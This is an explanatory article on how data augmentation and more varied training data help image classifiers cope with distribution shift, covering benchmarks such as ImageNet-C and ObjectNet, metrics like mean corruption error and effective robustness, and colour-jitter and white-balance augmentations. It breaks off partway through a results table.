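# Data augmentation and dataset diversity as defences against distribution shift in image classifiers

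## What distribution shift is and how robustness to it is measured

An image classifier assigns a picture one label, such as "mug" or "sea turtle", from a fixed list. Most are neural networks that learn from labelled examples, and developers usually test them on pictures set aside from the same collection. Distribution shift is a difference between the distribution of a model's training images and that of the images it is later tested or used on. Images from the training distribution are called in-distribution, and images from any other are called out-of-distribution (OOD). Accuracy usually falls under a shift, sometimes by a few percentage points and sometimes to almost zero, even on images a person would easily recognise.

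Two common defences against distribution shift change the training data. Data augmentation trains the classifier on altered copies of images (flipped, recoloured or blurred) that keep the original label. The other defence is to collect more varied images, especially for pretraining. How well either works depends on the type of shift and on how robustness is measured.

### Which changes count as a shift

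Nuisance variation is variation in an image that does not change the correct label. The correct label for a photograph of a red mug is still "mug" if the light is dimmed, the camera is moved to the left, the file is saved at low quality, or the scene is painted in watercolour instead. Replacing the mug with a bowl changes the label. A camera angle that hides the handle, or a heavy blur, is an awkward case because the image may no longer contain enough information to tell a mug from a bowl. What counts as nuisance also depends on the task, since colour is irrelevant to a model that sorts mugs from bowls but determines the label for one that sorts red mugs from blue ones.

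Covariate shift occurs when $P(X)$, the frequency of different images $X$, changes while $P(Y|X)$, the probability of each correct label $Y$ given the image, stays the same. A model trained on daylight photographs faces covariate shift when it is used at night, because dark pictures become common but a dark picture of a mug is still labelled "mug". *A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions* (Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes covariate shift from label shift, where the proportions of the classes change, and from concept shift, where the mapping from images to labels changes (as when a second team of annotators labels the same mugs "cup"). In the survey's medical example of covariate shift, a model trained on one hospital's images may lose accuracy on images from another hospital's equipment, although doctors can read both.

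Even when $P(Y|X)$ is stable, a classifier can fail under distribution shift, because training ties it to the right answers only for the kinds of image in the training set. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power*, point out that the general problem has no solution without some restriction on how the training and test distributions relate. In their example, a person might tell tortoises from sea turtles by the shell or the feet. But people mostly photograph sea turtles in the sea and tortoises on land, so a classifier can score well by relying on the background, and it will then misclassify a tortoise in the water.

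Wiles, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift*, define distribution shift more exactly. They treat each image as generated from several attributes, one of which is the label and the rest nuisances. They assume that the process generating images from attributes stays fixed, and that a shift changes how often each combination of attributes occurs. For example, if the task is to name a shape and colour is a nuisance, colour and shape may be correlated in training but not in the test, or one colour may be rare in training or missing altogether. When a colour is missing, they require that training include at least two others, so that the model has a chance to learn to give the same output whatever the colour. Augmentation and varied data can both supply examples for learning this invariance.

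The nuisance attribute is often an image's overall style or its source. A domain is a group of images that share a style or source, such as photographs, sketches or slides from one hospital.

### ImageNet, pretraining and CLIP

Most of this research uses ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. Its usual version has about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes, plus a validation set of 50,000 images that serves as the standard test set (*Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, 2024). Studies often use two networks as reference points, AlexNet from 2012 and ResNet-50, a 50-layer network from 2015.

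Pretraining means training a network first on a large general dataset, and fine-tuning means continuing to train it on data from the target task. For instance, *The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2020) tested a network that its developers had pretrained on about 1 billion Instagram images, with hashtags as labels, and then fine-tuned on ImageNet.

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, is a family of models that learn to match images with their captions. One network turns an image into a vector (a list of numbers) and another does the same for text. Training pulls the vectors of matching pairs together and pushes mismatched ones apart. The original models were trained on 400 million pairs from the web. To classify a picture, the user writes a phrase for each candidate class ("a photo of a mug", "a photo of a bowl") and picks the one whose vector is closest to the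 picture's. Sorting images into named classes without training on labelled examples for that task is called zero-shot classification. The term only rules out labelled examples, and the 400 million pairs may well have included pictures much like the test pictures.

### What the main test sets change

Researchers measure robustness to distribution shift by scoring a model on its ordinary test set and then on one that differs in some known respect. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) compares 204 ImageNet models and introduces a measure called effective robustness. It also divides the shifted test sets by origin. A synthetic shift comes from a program that modifies existing images, while a natural shift comes from unmodified images that people made or collected in a different way.

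ImageNet-C is the main synthetic set. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, took the ImageNet validation images and applied 15 types of corruption at 5 severities each:

- noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse
- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom
- weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness
- digital: contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression

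Every image therefore has 75 corrupted versions and a clean original, so any loss of accuracy can be attributed to the corruption. The set is for testing only. Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on the same corruptions, because they want to measure how well a model handles distortions it wasn't trained on, but they permit training with random crops, mirror images and other kinds of distortion.

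ImageNetV2 was designed to match the original ImageNet test set as closely as possible. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) gathered 10,000 new photographs from the same photo-sharing site, uploaded in a similar period, and reused the original labelling instructions. Accuracy still fell by 11 to 14 points across a wide range of models. The ranking of the models hardly changed, and the more accurate models tended to lose less, so Recht and colleagues concluded that the drop came from slightly harder images rather than from a decade of tuning on the old test set. The size of the drop is debatable, since Hendrycks and colleagues cite a later analysis that found statistical biases in how ImageNetV2 was assembled and put the corrected drop at 3.6%.

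Two test sets change the artistic style of the images. ImageNet-R, by Hendrycks and colleagues, holds 30,000 renditions of objects from 200 ImageNet classes, such as paintings, cartoons, embroidery, origami, tattoos and toys. ImageNet's annotators were told to exclude such renditions, so a model trained only on ImageNet has seen few of them. An ordinary ResNet-50 misclassified 7.9% of the normal test photographs from those 200 classes and 63.9% of the renditions. ImageNet-Sketch, by Wang, Ge and colleagues, is narrower in style but covers all 1,000 classes, with 50 black-and-white sketches for each. They searched the web for "sketch of" and the class name, then removed the bad matches by hand. AlexNet classifies about 56% of the ordinary validation images correctly, but only 12% of the sketches.

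ImageNet-A contains unaltered photographs chosen because they are hard for classifiers. For *Natural Adversarial Examples*, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) downloaded large numbers of pictures for 200 ImageNet classes, deleted those that ResNet-50 models classified correctly, and picked 7,500 clear, single-object images from the rest. Of 81,413 dragonfly pictures, 8,925 remained after the deletions and 80 were included in the final set. The team estimates that people classify about 90% of ImageNet-A correctly, whereas DenseNet-121, which was not used in the filtering, reached about 2%.

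ObjectNet is used to measure robustness to changes in viewpoint. *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models* (2021) describes how crowd workers photographed objects for it under controls on background, rotation and camera angle. These controls remove a regularity of everyday photography, in which chairs are usually upright and facing the camera. Researchers score ImageNet models only on the 113 ObjectNet classes that overlap with ImageNet's.

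DomainNet has 345 classes, each of which appears in six domains: photographs, paintings, sketches, clip art, infographics and quick doodles from an online drawing game. An experimenter can leave a whole domain, or one class in one domain, out of the training data and then test on the omitted images.

WILDS is a collection of datasets with distribution shifts that arise in practice. In iWildCam, the model must name the animal in pictures from camera traps, which are unattended cameras triggered by passing animals. The OOD test pictures come from traps at places absent from the training set. Background, vegetation, lighting and the mix of species all differ from trap to trap. Because the species mix changes, iWildCam is not a pure case of covariate shift. In Camelyon17, the model must tell whether a small patch of a lymph-node slide contains tumour tissue, and the OOD test slides come from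 a hospital that supplied none for training. Wiles and colleagues note that hospitals may use different equipment, which leads to different staining of the cells, so the colours vary with the hospital.

None of these sets is out-of-distribution for every model. ImageNet-R is a shift for a model trained only on ImageNet, but less of one for a model trained on Instagram images, which include many drawings and cartoons. Images from the wider web also include many examples of fog, blur and bad compression. LAION-C, a later set, therefore uses distortions meant to be unfamiliar even to models trained on web images.

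### Mean corruption error

The usual score on ImageNet-C is the mean corruption error, or mCE. Let $e_f(c,s)$ be the share of images that model $f$ gets wrong under corruption type $c$ at severity $s$. Hendrycks and Dietterich add up the errors over the five severities, divide by the same sum for AlexNet, and average the result over the 15 types:

$$\mathrm{CE}_f(c) = \frac{e_f(c,1) + \dots + e_f(c,5)}{e_{\mathrm{AlexNet}}(c,1) + \dots + e_{\mathrm{AlexNet}}(c,5)}, \qquad \mathrm{mCE}(f) = \frac{\mathrm{CE}_f(1) + \dots + \mathrm{CE}_f(15)}{15}$$

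Researchers usually multiply the figure by 100, so AlexNet scores 100, and lower is better. Dividing by AlexNet's error adjusts for some corruptions being harder than others. Fog hides an object more often than a change of brightness does, and in a plain average the hard corruptions would contribute most of the error. Hendrycks and Dietterich say that any baseline would do in place of AlexNet.

Corruption error expresses a model's error rate as a percentage of AlexNet's, so the same gain in percentage points lowers it more on corruptions where AlexNet makes fewer errors. For example, if AlexNet misclassified 80% of foggy images and 40% of brightened ones, and a newer model misclassified 60% and 20%, the newer model would be 20 points better on both. Its corruption error would be 75 for fog and 50 for brightness.

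Published figures are not always directly comparable. *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* reports plain mean accuracy over 19 corruption types, including the four extra types that Hendrycks and Dietterich supplied for development. *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020) warns that different groups have prepared the data in slightly different ways.

A deeper problem is that mCE mixes robustness with general accuracy. ResNet-50 has an mCE of 76.7, far better than AlexNet's 100, but it also misclassifies far fewer clean images (23.9% against 43.5%). Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore computed a relative version, which subtracts each model's clean error before dividing, to measure only the error that corruption adds. By this measure, ResNet is no more robust than AlexNet and seems, if anything, less so.

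### Effective robustness

The same confusion affects natural shifts, where a more accurate model also tends to do better on the shifted test. Recht and colleagues found that the relation is almost linear on ImageNetV2, where accuracy is about 1.11 times the original accuracy minus 20.2 points. For ResNet-152, which scores 78.3% on the original test, the formula gives 66.7%, and the measured accuracy was 67.0%.

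Taori and colleagues took this regularity as the baseline that a robust model has to beat. They define the effective robustness of a model $f$ as

$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{shift}}(f) - \beta\big(\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{standard}}(f)\big)$$

where $\beta$ is a curve that predicts shifted accuracy from standard accuracy. They fit it only to ordinary models, meaning ones trained on the standard ImageNet training set with no special measure for robustness, and there were 78 of these. Where a shifted set covers fewer classes than ImageNet, they measure standard accuracy on the matching classes. Before fitting, as Taori and colleagues explain in their appendix, they rescale the accuracies with the logit function, $\log(p/(1-p))$. This stretches the top and bottom of the scale, so that a step from 95% to 96% counts for more than one from 50% to 51%. A straight line on that scale explains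 nearly all the variation among ordinary models on ImageNetV2 and about 95% of it on ObjectNet.

Suppose the fitted line predicts that a model with 75% accuracy on the standard test will have 60% accuracy on the shifted test.

| Invented model | Standard accuracy | Predicted shifted accuracy | Actual shifted accuracy | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 75% | 60% | 60% | 0 points |
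| With defence A | 75% | 60% | 68% | +8 points |
| With defence B | 80% | 66% | 66% | 0 points |
| With defence C | 65% | 49% | 54% | +5 points |

Defence A adds 8 points of accuracy under the shift and leaves standard accuracy unchanged. Defence B adds 6 points under the shift, but it also raises standard accuracy, and the 6 points are what the line relating standard to shifted accuracy predicts from that rise. A better network or longer training would have had the same effect, so there is no sign that defence B did anything about the shift in particular. A paper that reported only the shifted test could still present the 6 points as a gain in robustness.

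Defence C shows why effective robustness is not enough on its own. The model is 5 points above the line, yet it is less accurate than the undefended model on both tests. Taori and colleagues therefore also measure relative robustness, which is the shifted accuracy of the model with the defence minus that of the same model without it. For C, this is minus 6 points. They want a useful defence to score above zero on both measures.

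Taori and colleagues imagine one model whose accuracy falls from 80% to 75% under a shift and another whose accuracy falls from 90% to 76%. The first loses much less accuracy, but someone choosing a model to deploy may still prefer the second because it is slightly more accurate after the shift. A researcher judging a defence needs to know whether augmentation or varied data improved robustness beyond what ordinary progress in accuracy would have achieved, and accuracy after the shift is not enough to determine that.

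The measure is reliable only if the line is a suitable baseline. A single line does not fit the results on ImageNet-A. Models weaker than ResNet-50 score near chance, while for stronger models each extra point on ImageNet comes with at least 8 extra points on ImageNet-A, so Taori and colleagues had to fit the line in two pieces. The line may also be a poor baseline for models trained on other data. The models that define it were trained on ImageNet, which gives them an advantage on the standard test. A zero-shot CLIP model lacks that advantage, so it may sit above the line partly because its standard score is lower than its general ability would suggest.

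## How training on transformed images teaches invariance

A model is invariant to a transformation if applying that transformation to the input doesn't change the output. A classifier that gives the same answer for a photograph of a mug and a darker copy is invariant to that darkening. Engineers can build a few invariances into a network's design, but data augmentation can teach invariance to almost any change a program can make to an image.

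### The augmented objective

Ordinary training searches for parameters $\theta$ (the network's adjustable numbers) that minimise the average loss over $n$ training images. The loss $L$ measures how badly the prediction for image $x_i$ fits its label $y_i$. Augmentation replaces each image's loss with its expected loss under a random transformation $t$, drawn from a distribution $Q$ that the developer chooses:

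$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{E}_{t\sim Q}\big[L(\theta;\, t(x_i),\, y_i)\big]$$

For example, $Q$ might mirror the image half the time and then multiply its brightness by a random factor between 0.5 and 1.5. The label $y_i$ stays fixed for every $t$, so the developer is assuming, based on knowledge of the task, that mirroring and brightness don't affect the label.

The number of possible copies is usually huge or infinite, so developers don't compute the expectation exactly. Chen, Dobriban and Lee (2020), in *A Group-Theoretic Framework for Data Augmentation*, set out the usual procedure. One training step goes as follows:

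1. Draw a small random batch of training images.
2. Draw a new random transformation for each image in the batch and apply it.
3. Compute the loss on the transformed images with their original labels, and the gradient of that loss, which gives the direction in parameter space that raises the loss fastest.
4. Move the parameters a small distance in the opposite direction.

Suppose the batch includes a photograph of a red mug and the random draw halves its brightness. If the network gives "mug" a probability of 0.6, the usual loss (minus the natural logarithm of the correct label's probability) is 0.51. At a probability of 0.9 the loss would be 0.11, so the training step changes the parameters to make "mug" more probable for the dark picture. The next time this photograph comes up, it may be brightened and mirrored, but its label will still be "mug". On average, the gradient from one random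 copy equals the gradient of the full objective, so training works towards that objective even though each step uses only one copy of each image.

Drawing the transformations afresh matters. Gontijo-Lopes, Smullin and colleagues (2021), in *Tradeoffs in Data Augmentation*, also tried transforming the whole training set once and reusing the same altered images throughout. For almost every transformation, this gave lower test accuracy than no augmentation. Some crops improved accuracy, but by less than the statistical error.

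### Averaging over all the copies

Chen and colleagues use group theory to explain why augmentation helps. A set of transformations is a group if each one can be undone by a member of the set and applying any two in sequence has the same effect as applying a single member. Rotations form a group, and so do mirroring an image and leaving it unchanged, taken together. The orbit of an image is the set of all copies that the group's transformations can produce from it.

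They begin with exact invariance, where transformed images and their labels have the same distribution as the originals. Mirrored photographs of mugs would then be exactly as common as unmirrored ones. Take any number $f(X)$ that depends on a random image $X$, such as the loss at some fixed setting of the parameters, and let $\bar f(X)$ be its average over the orbit of $X$. The two have the same mean, and the variance splits into two parts:

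$$\mathrm{Var}\, f(X) = \mathrm{Var}\, \bar f(X) + \mathbb{E}_X\big[\mathrm{Var}_{t}\, f(tX)\big]$$

The last term is the variance within each image's set of copies, and averaging over the copies removes it. In an invented example, one photograph and its mirror image have losses of 0.2 and 0.6, and a second photograph and its mirror image have losses of 0.6 and 1.0. The variance of the four losses is 0.08. The averages for the two pairs are 0.4 and 0.8, with a variance of 0.04, so averaging halves the variance and leaves the mean at 0.6.

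The same formula applies to the gradient. Because the gradient varies less, the trained parameters depend less on which images happened to be in the training set, much as they would if the set were larger. The gain is greatest when the gradient differs a lot between transformed copies of the same image. Crops do not form a group, because cropping can't be undone, but Chen and colleagues show that the variance still falls. In a small demonstration on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes, flips and crops raised test accuracy, and they helped more when the training set was cut in half.

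Real photographs are rarely invariant in this exact sense, because upside-down trees and very dark mugs are less common than upright trees and well-lit mugs. Averaging over an image's transformed copies therefore gives a different expected value from using the original alone, which adds bias. Chen and colleagues bound this bias by the Wasserstein distance between the original and transformed data, which is roughly the average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. Variance shrinks as the training set grows but this bias does not, so an augmentation that helps with a thousand images may hurt with a million, at least on test images like the training images.

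The bias can be useful under a distribution shift. Chen and colleagues count it as error because they evaluate the model on the training distribution. If the test images come from a different distribution, the fit lost through augmentation may have failed on them anyway.

### A worked example with two cues

A made-up regression problem illustrates this trade-off. A model must predict a number $y$, with mean 0 and variance 1, from two cues. The shape cue $s$ is $y$ plus noise of variance 0.25, and the colour cue $c$ is $y$ plus noise of variance 0.05. The two noise terms are independent of $y$ and of each other. Colour is a nuisance variable that happens to follow $y$ very closely in the training data.

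Least squares gives shape a weight of 0.16 and colour a weight of 0.80. For a linear model, these weights minimise the mean squared error on the training data, which is 0.04.

Now augment the data by adding random noise $\varepsilon$ of variance 0.95 to the colour cue, while $y$ stays fixed. Since $\varepsilon$ is independent of everything else, the expected loss with weights $w_s$ and $w_c$ becomes

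$$\mathbb{E}\big[(y - w_s s - w_c(c+\varepsilon))^2\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[(y - w_s s - w_c c)^2\big] + 0.95\,w_c^2$$

Augmentation penalises the colour weight but not the shape weight. The best weights are now 0.67 for shape and 0.17 for colour. The table compares the models on unaugmented test data, first with colour still following $y$ and then with colour independent of $y$ but equally variable.

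| Invented model | Shape weight | Colour weight | Error, in-distribution | Error, colour independent of $y$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | 0.16 | 0.80 | 0.04 | 1.38 |
| Noise of variance 0.95 on colour | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Shape only | 0.80 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

After the shift, the unaugmented model does worse than always predicting zero, which would give an error of 1. The augmented model avoids most of this increase in error, but its in-distribution error is 0.14 rather than 0.04, and more training data would not close that gap. Whether augmentation helps overall depends on how often the shift occurs. With these numbers, it lowers the overall error once more than about 8% of test cases come from the shifted distribution.

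Chen and colleagues leave added noise out of their theory because it can never preserve the distribution exactly. In the example, the noise raises the variance of the colour cue from 1.05 to 2.00.

### Augmentation does not guarantee invariance

The augmented model in the example still gives colour some weight. If the augmentation had instead reversed the sign of the colour cue half the time, the colour weight would have dropped to exactly zero. *On the Benefits of Invariance in Neural Networks* (Lyle, van der Wilk and colleagues, 2020) proves a general version of this for linear models. Minimising the augmented loss gives an exactly invariant model if the loss is strictly convex, as squared error is in a typical regression, and the transformations form a group that acts linearly on the input.

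Neural networks have no such guarantee. The augmented objective measures only the average loss on the transformed training images, so a network can reach a low loss without being invariant on other images. Lyle and colleagues trained networks on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with rotations by multiples of 90 degrees, and measured how much each network's output varied between rotated copies of the same image. During training, this variation became small on new digits but increased on FashionMNIST, which has pictures of clothing in the same format.

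These were small, fully connected networks, which have no built-in structure for images, so the size of the failure may not carry over to modern classifiers. But the failure shows that testing invariance on in-distribution images isn't enough to establish invariance under a shift.

Lyle and colleagues recommend averaging the network's outputs over transformed copies at test time as well. If the average covers the whole group of transformations, the result is guaranteed to be invariant for any input, but the network must run once per copy. AugMix encourages invariance directly during training, with a loss term that penalises different predictions for altered copies of the same image.

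### Affinity and diversity

Early users of augmentation often assumed that the altered images should look like plausible new data. Some very effective augmentations don't, such as cutout, which blanks out a square patch of the image. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues therefore measured two properties of an augmentation. Affinity is the accuracy of a model trained without the augmentation on transformed validation images, relative to its accuracy on the untransformed ones:

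$$\text{affinity}(t) = \frac{\text{accuracy of the clean-trained model on transformed images}}{\text{accuracy of the clean-trained model on clean images}}$$

If a model scores 90% on clean images and 72% on rotated ones, the affinity of the rotation is 0.8. A value near 1 means that the transformation hardly affects what the model already does. Diversity measures how hard the augmented training set is to fit:

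$$\text{diversity}(t) = \frac{\text{final training loss with the augmentation}}{\text{final training loss without it}}$$

The team tested 204 augmentations on CIFAR-10 and more than 220 on ImageNet. Neither affinity nor diversity predicted test accuracy on its own. On CIFAR-10, for example, cutout and a 45-degree rotation of half the images each had an affinity below 0.83 but raised accuracy by more than 2 points. The two measures predicted accuracy better together. Among augmentations with similar diversity, those with higher affinity consistently led to higher accuracy, and for a given affinity, more diversity was generally better.

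Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues compared augmentations in pairs and checked whether the one that produced the more accurate model also had higher affinity, higher diversity, or both. It did in 99.1% of pairs on CIFAR-10 and 97.5% on ImageNet. This test is lenient because a stronger distortion will often have lower affinity and higher diversity than a weaker one, and such a pair passes no matter which augmentation produces the more accurate model. The comparisons that hold one measure roughly constant are better evidence.

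An experiment with 60-degree rotations shows the trade-off between the two properties. As the share of rotated images rose from 10% to 90%, affinity fell steadily, but test accuracy rose to a peak and then declined. Flipping every training image upside down, an extreme case, adds no variety and leaves the network no upright images to learn from. It cut test accuracy by almost 50%. When the flipping stopped after the first third of training, final accuracy was slightly higher than that of a model trained without flipping.

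All of these accuracies come from ordinary test sets. Affinity and diversity can therefore help explain why an augmentation improves in-distribution accuracy, but they do not show that it improves effective robustness. In the two-cue example, noise on the colour cue raises the unaugmented model's error from 0.04 to 0.65, so it is equivalent to a low-affinity augmentation. It also worsens in-distribution performance, but it is worthwhile because it disturbs the cue that later fails, which neither affinity nor diversity measures.

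### Augmentation as an intervention

Causal inference can describe which cues an augmentation should disturb. Suppose one hospital stains its tissue slides darker than other hospitals do and also treats more cancer patients. Dark slides would then contain tumours more often, although the stain has nothing to do with cancer. The hospital is a confounder, a common cause of the image's appearance and its label. An intervention that set each slide's darkness independently of the hospital, for instance by assigning stains at random, would break the link between darkness and tumours.

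Researchers can rarely restain the slides, but they can recolour the images. Akbar, Kilbertus and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Causal Effect Estimation using Outcome Invariant Data Augmentation*, work out when this kind of substitution is valid. They treat the outcome as a function $f$ of the input $X$ plus the effects of hidden causes and noise. An augmentation $t$ is outcome-invariant if $f(t(x)) = f(x)$ for every input $x$, meaning that the alteration would not have changed the true outcome. Applying such an augmentation to data already collected gives exactly the same distribution as changing the process that produced $X$. Causal researchers call this kind of change to the process a soft intervention because it does not fix $X$ at a chosen value.

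Similarly, we can read noise on the colour cue in the worked example as partly replacing the process that ties colour to $y$. Drawing colour completely at random would fully replace that process and reduce the colour weight to zero.

For a linear model with normally distributed variables and unlimited data, Akbar and colleagues prove that outcome-invariant augmentation never increases the causal error, which is the distance between the learned function and $f$ when someone sets the inputs independently. The augmentation reduces that error only if it perturbs the spurious features, which are those the confounder has linked to the outcome. In the hospital case, randomly recolouring the slides could help, but mirroring them would not change the stain. In-distribution error may still rise, as it did in the worked example, because the theorem concerns performance under interventions.

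The theorem assumes unlimited data, so this benefit is also distinct from the variance reduction that Chen and colleagues describe. More images from the same hospitals would not remove the confounding. Akbar and colleagues therefore kept the augmented dataset the same size as the original in their experiments, so that a gain could not come from extra samples.

One experiment used Coloured MNIST, in which a digit's colour correlates with its label during training and the correlation reverses at test time. Training with small random changes to hue, brightness, contrast, saturation and position worked substantially better than training without them. Augmentation also reduced error in the other experiments, which used simulated data and nine-pixel images from an optical device. None of the experiments used ordinary photographs.

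Akbar and colleagues conclude that practitioners may apply outcome-invariant augmentations generously, in the hope that some will alter a spurious feature. Earlier causal accounts, which treated each augmented image as a counterfactual (how that particular image would have looked under other conditions), needed stronger assumptions, such as knowledge of the full causal model. The advice still depends heavily on outcome invariance, and Akbar and colleagues leave for future work the case where it does not hold.

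### When a transformation changes the label

Turning a handwritten 6 upside down makes it look like a 9. If the augmentation keeps the label "6", the training set contains near-identical images with different labels. Suppose the two digits are equally common, each looks exactly like the other after a half-turn, and the augmentation turns half of the images. A picture that looks like a 9 is then equally likely to have the label "6" or "9". The network can do no better than give each label a probability of 50%, even with more training data.

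Half-turns do less damage when they are rarer. If the augmentation turns 20% of the images, then 80% of the pictures that look like a 9 still have the label "9". The network will correctly predict "9" but give it a probability of only 80%, so it will be less confident than it should be on ordinary upright digits. If the augmentation turns more than half of the images, most of the pictures that look like a 9 will have the wrong label, "6".

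Whether a transformation is safe depends on the classes. Lyle and colleagues point out that no rotation makes a shoe look like a T-shirt, so rotation is harmless for clothing. A random change of hue would make the labels wrong for a model that sorts red mugs from blue ones. A transformation may also preserve most labels and damage only a few classes, and average accuracy can hide the harm.

In causal terms, a transformation can intervene on a feature that the network needs to predict the label. Training then teaches the network to ignore that feature, and stronger augmentation or a larger penalty for inconsistent predictions makes the problem worse.

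### Whether invariance transfers from common classes to rare ones

Augmentation is less necessary if a network can learn from some classes that lighting is irrelevant and apply this to the rest. Zhou, Tajwar and colleagues tested this in *Do Deep Networks Transfer Invariances Across Classes?* (2022), using Kuzushiji-49, a set of handwritten Japanese characters in 49 classes. They removed images until the largest class had 4,828 examples and the smallest had 5. They made three versions of the dataset, which varied the rotation of the characters, the intensity of the background or the thickness of the strokes. Each training image received one fixed random transformation, so the variation was presented as it would be in collected photographs.

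To measure invariance, Zhou and colleagues compared the class probabilities $\hat P$ that a network gave to a held-out image $x$ and to a transformed copy $x'$:

$$\text{eKLD} = \mathbb{E}_{x,\,x'}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\hat P(\cdot\,|\,x)\,\|\,\hat P(\cdot\,|\,x')\big)\big]$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more. For two classes, a change from 90% and 10% to 60% and 40% gives a divergence of about 0.23.

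In all three versions, the networks were less invariant on smaller classes. The pattern held across 30 datasets, each with a different random choice of which classes were rare. Showing the rare classes more often later in training made the networks somewhat more invariant, but a large gap remained. This method repeats the same few images, so a class with five rotated characters still has only five.

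Rare classes have both fewer original characters and fewer examples of the transformation than common ones. To separate these effects, Zhou and colleagues built datasets in which every class had the same number of originals, and larger classes only had more transformed versions of them. The smaller classes still showed less invariance, so they mainly lacked variation in the nuisance factor. The networks were small and trained from scratch, so the result may not hold for models with varied pretraining. Still, it suggests that collecting varied images of common objects does not reliably produce invariance for rare ones.

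When developers know the transformation, they can use augmentation to supply the missing variation directly. Zhou and colleagues also tried to learn the transformation from the data. They trained a generative model to turn one image into plausible variants without telling it the class, then used it to make altered copies of the training images. When rare classes were already being sampled more often, using these copies raised average per-class accuracy from 42.2% to 50.0% with varying backgrounds and from 39.5% to 49.2% with varying stroke thickness. On an imbalanced set of German traffic signs, where the lighting and backgrounds vary naturally, accuracy rose from 64.5% to 75.2%.

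The traffic-sign result depended on restricting the generated images to classes with at most 25 examples. When the team used them for every class, accuracy was only 66.2%. On an imbalanced version of CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, accuracy was 41.0% without generated images, 39.8% with unrestricted use, and 42.7% with restricted use. Zhou and colleagues attribute the losses partly to poor image quality and partly to generated images that no longer match their label, which is more likely when classes are similar. On iNaturalist, a collection of photographs of 8,142 species, the method brought no improvement.

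Hand-chosen transformations were still competitive where they suited the data. RandAugment, which applies random combinations of standard image operations, reached 45.5% on the same imbalanced CIFAR-100 with the ordinary loss, compared with 42.7% for the generative model.

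## Colour and lighting transformations

Colour jitter is the usual hand-chosen augmentation for changes in colour and lighting. It alters the brightness, contrast, saturation and hue of each training image by random amounts, and developers often also convert a random share of the images to greyscale. Other transformations each imitate one physical cause of colour change, such as a camera error or a different lamp.

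### Colour jitter, operation by operation

A digital image stores each pixel as red, green and blue channel values, usually from 0 to 255. For example, a pixel in a photograph of a red mug might have the values (200, 80, 40). Its grey level, a weighted average that approximates how bright it looks, is 0.299 × 200 + 0.587 × 80 + 0.114 × 40, or about 111. In this example, the average grey level of the whole photograph is 120.

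In common implementations, brightness, contrast and saturation share one formula. Each channel value $x$ becomes

$$x' = c\,x + (1-c)\,g$$

where $c$ is a random factor and $g$ is zero for brightness, the photograph's average grey level for contrast, and the pixel's own grey level for saturation.

| Operation | Setting | New pixel |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness | $c = 1.5$, $g = 0$ | (255, 120, 60) |
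| Contrast | $c = 0.5$, $g = 120$ | (160, 100, 80) |
| Saturation | $c = 0.5$, $g = 111$ | (156, 96, 76) |
| Hue | shift of 120 degrees | (40, 200, 80) |
| Greyscale | every channel set to 111 | (111, 111, 111) |

Multiplying a red value of 200 by 1.5 gives 300, but the scale stops at 255, so the program clips the result to 255. Because clipping destroys information, dividing the clipped value by 1.5 gives 170 rather than 200, and two different pixels may become identical.

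Hue is an angle on a colour circle with red at 0 degrees, green at 120 and blue at 240. The mug pixel has a hue of 15 degrees. A shift of 120 degrees moves the red value to the green channel, the green value to blue and the blue value to red, which turns the mug green. A shift of 36 degrees gives (200, 176, 40), a mustard yellow.

Lengyel, Strafforello and colleagues (2023), in *Color Equivariant Convolutional Networks*, treat a hue shift as a rotation about the line on which all three channels are equal. Greys lie on that line, so the rotation doesn't change them. The other operations in the table may make a grey pixel lighter or darker, but they keep it grey. A warm lamp, by contrast, tints both the mug and the white wall behind it. If the lamp multiplied the channels by, say, 1.2, 1.0 and 0.7, a grey pixel of (100, 100, 100) would become (120, 100, 70). Standard colour jitter therefore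 varies the mug's colour but does not quite reproduce a change in lighting.

### Imitating white-balance errors

White balance is a camera's correction for the colour of the light. The camera estimates that colour and rescales the channels so that white objects look white, then applies further non-linear changes to colour and tone. A wrong estimate leaves a colour cast over the whole photograph. People tend to delete these photographs, so datasets collected from the web contain few of them.

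Afifi and Brown (2019), in *What Else Can Fool Deep Learning?*, built an augmentation that imitates these casts. Rescaling the channels of a finished photograph does not reproduce them accurately, because the non-linear steps come after white balance. The method learns the change from examples instead:

1. Take 1,797 correctly balanced photographs and ten other renderings of each, which combine five colour temperatures with two styles of finishing. Colour temperature, in kelvin (K), describes light from orange (low) to blue (high).
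2. For each rendering, fit a matrix that predicts its three channels from nine terms of the correct photograph: $R$, $G$, $B$, their squares and their pairwise products.
3. For a new training image, find the 25 photographs with the most similar colours and average their matrices, with more weight on the closest matches.
4. Apply the averaged matrix to every pixel.

Afifi and Brown applied the method to ImageNet's validation images, and six networks, from AlexNet to ResNet-101, each lost between 10 and 11 percentage points of accuracy. Retraining on ImageNet required too much computation, so they tested the defence on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They compared it with HSV jitter, which changes hue, saturation and brightness, and with RGB jitter, which adds a separate random amount to each channel. They trained all the networks for the same number of steps.

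| AlexNet test images | No colour augmentation | HSV jitter | RGB jitter | White-balance augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, original | 93.3% | 92.3% | 92.2% | 92.6% |
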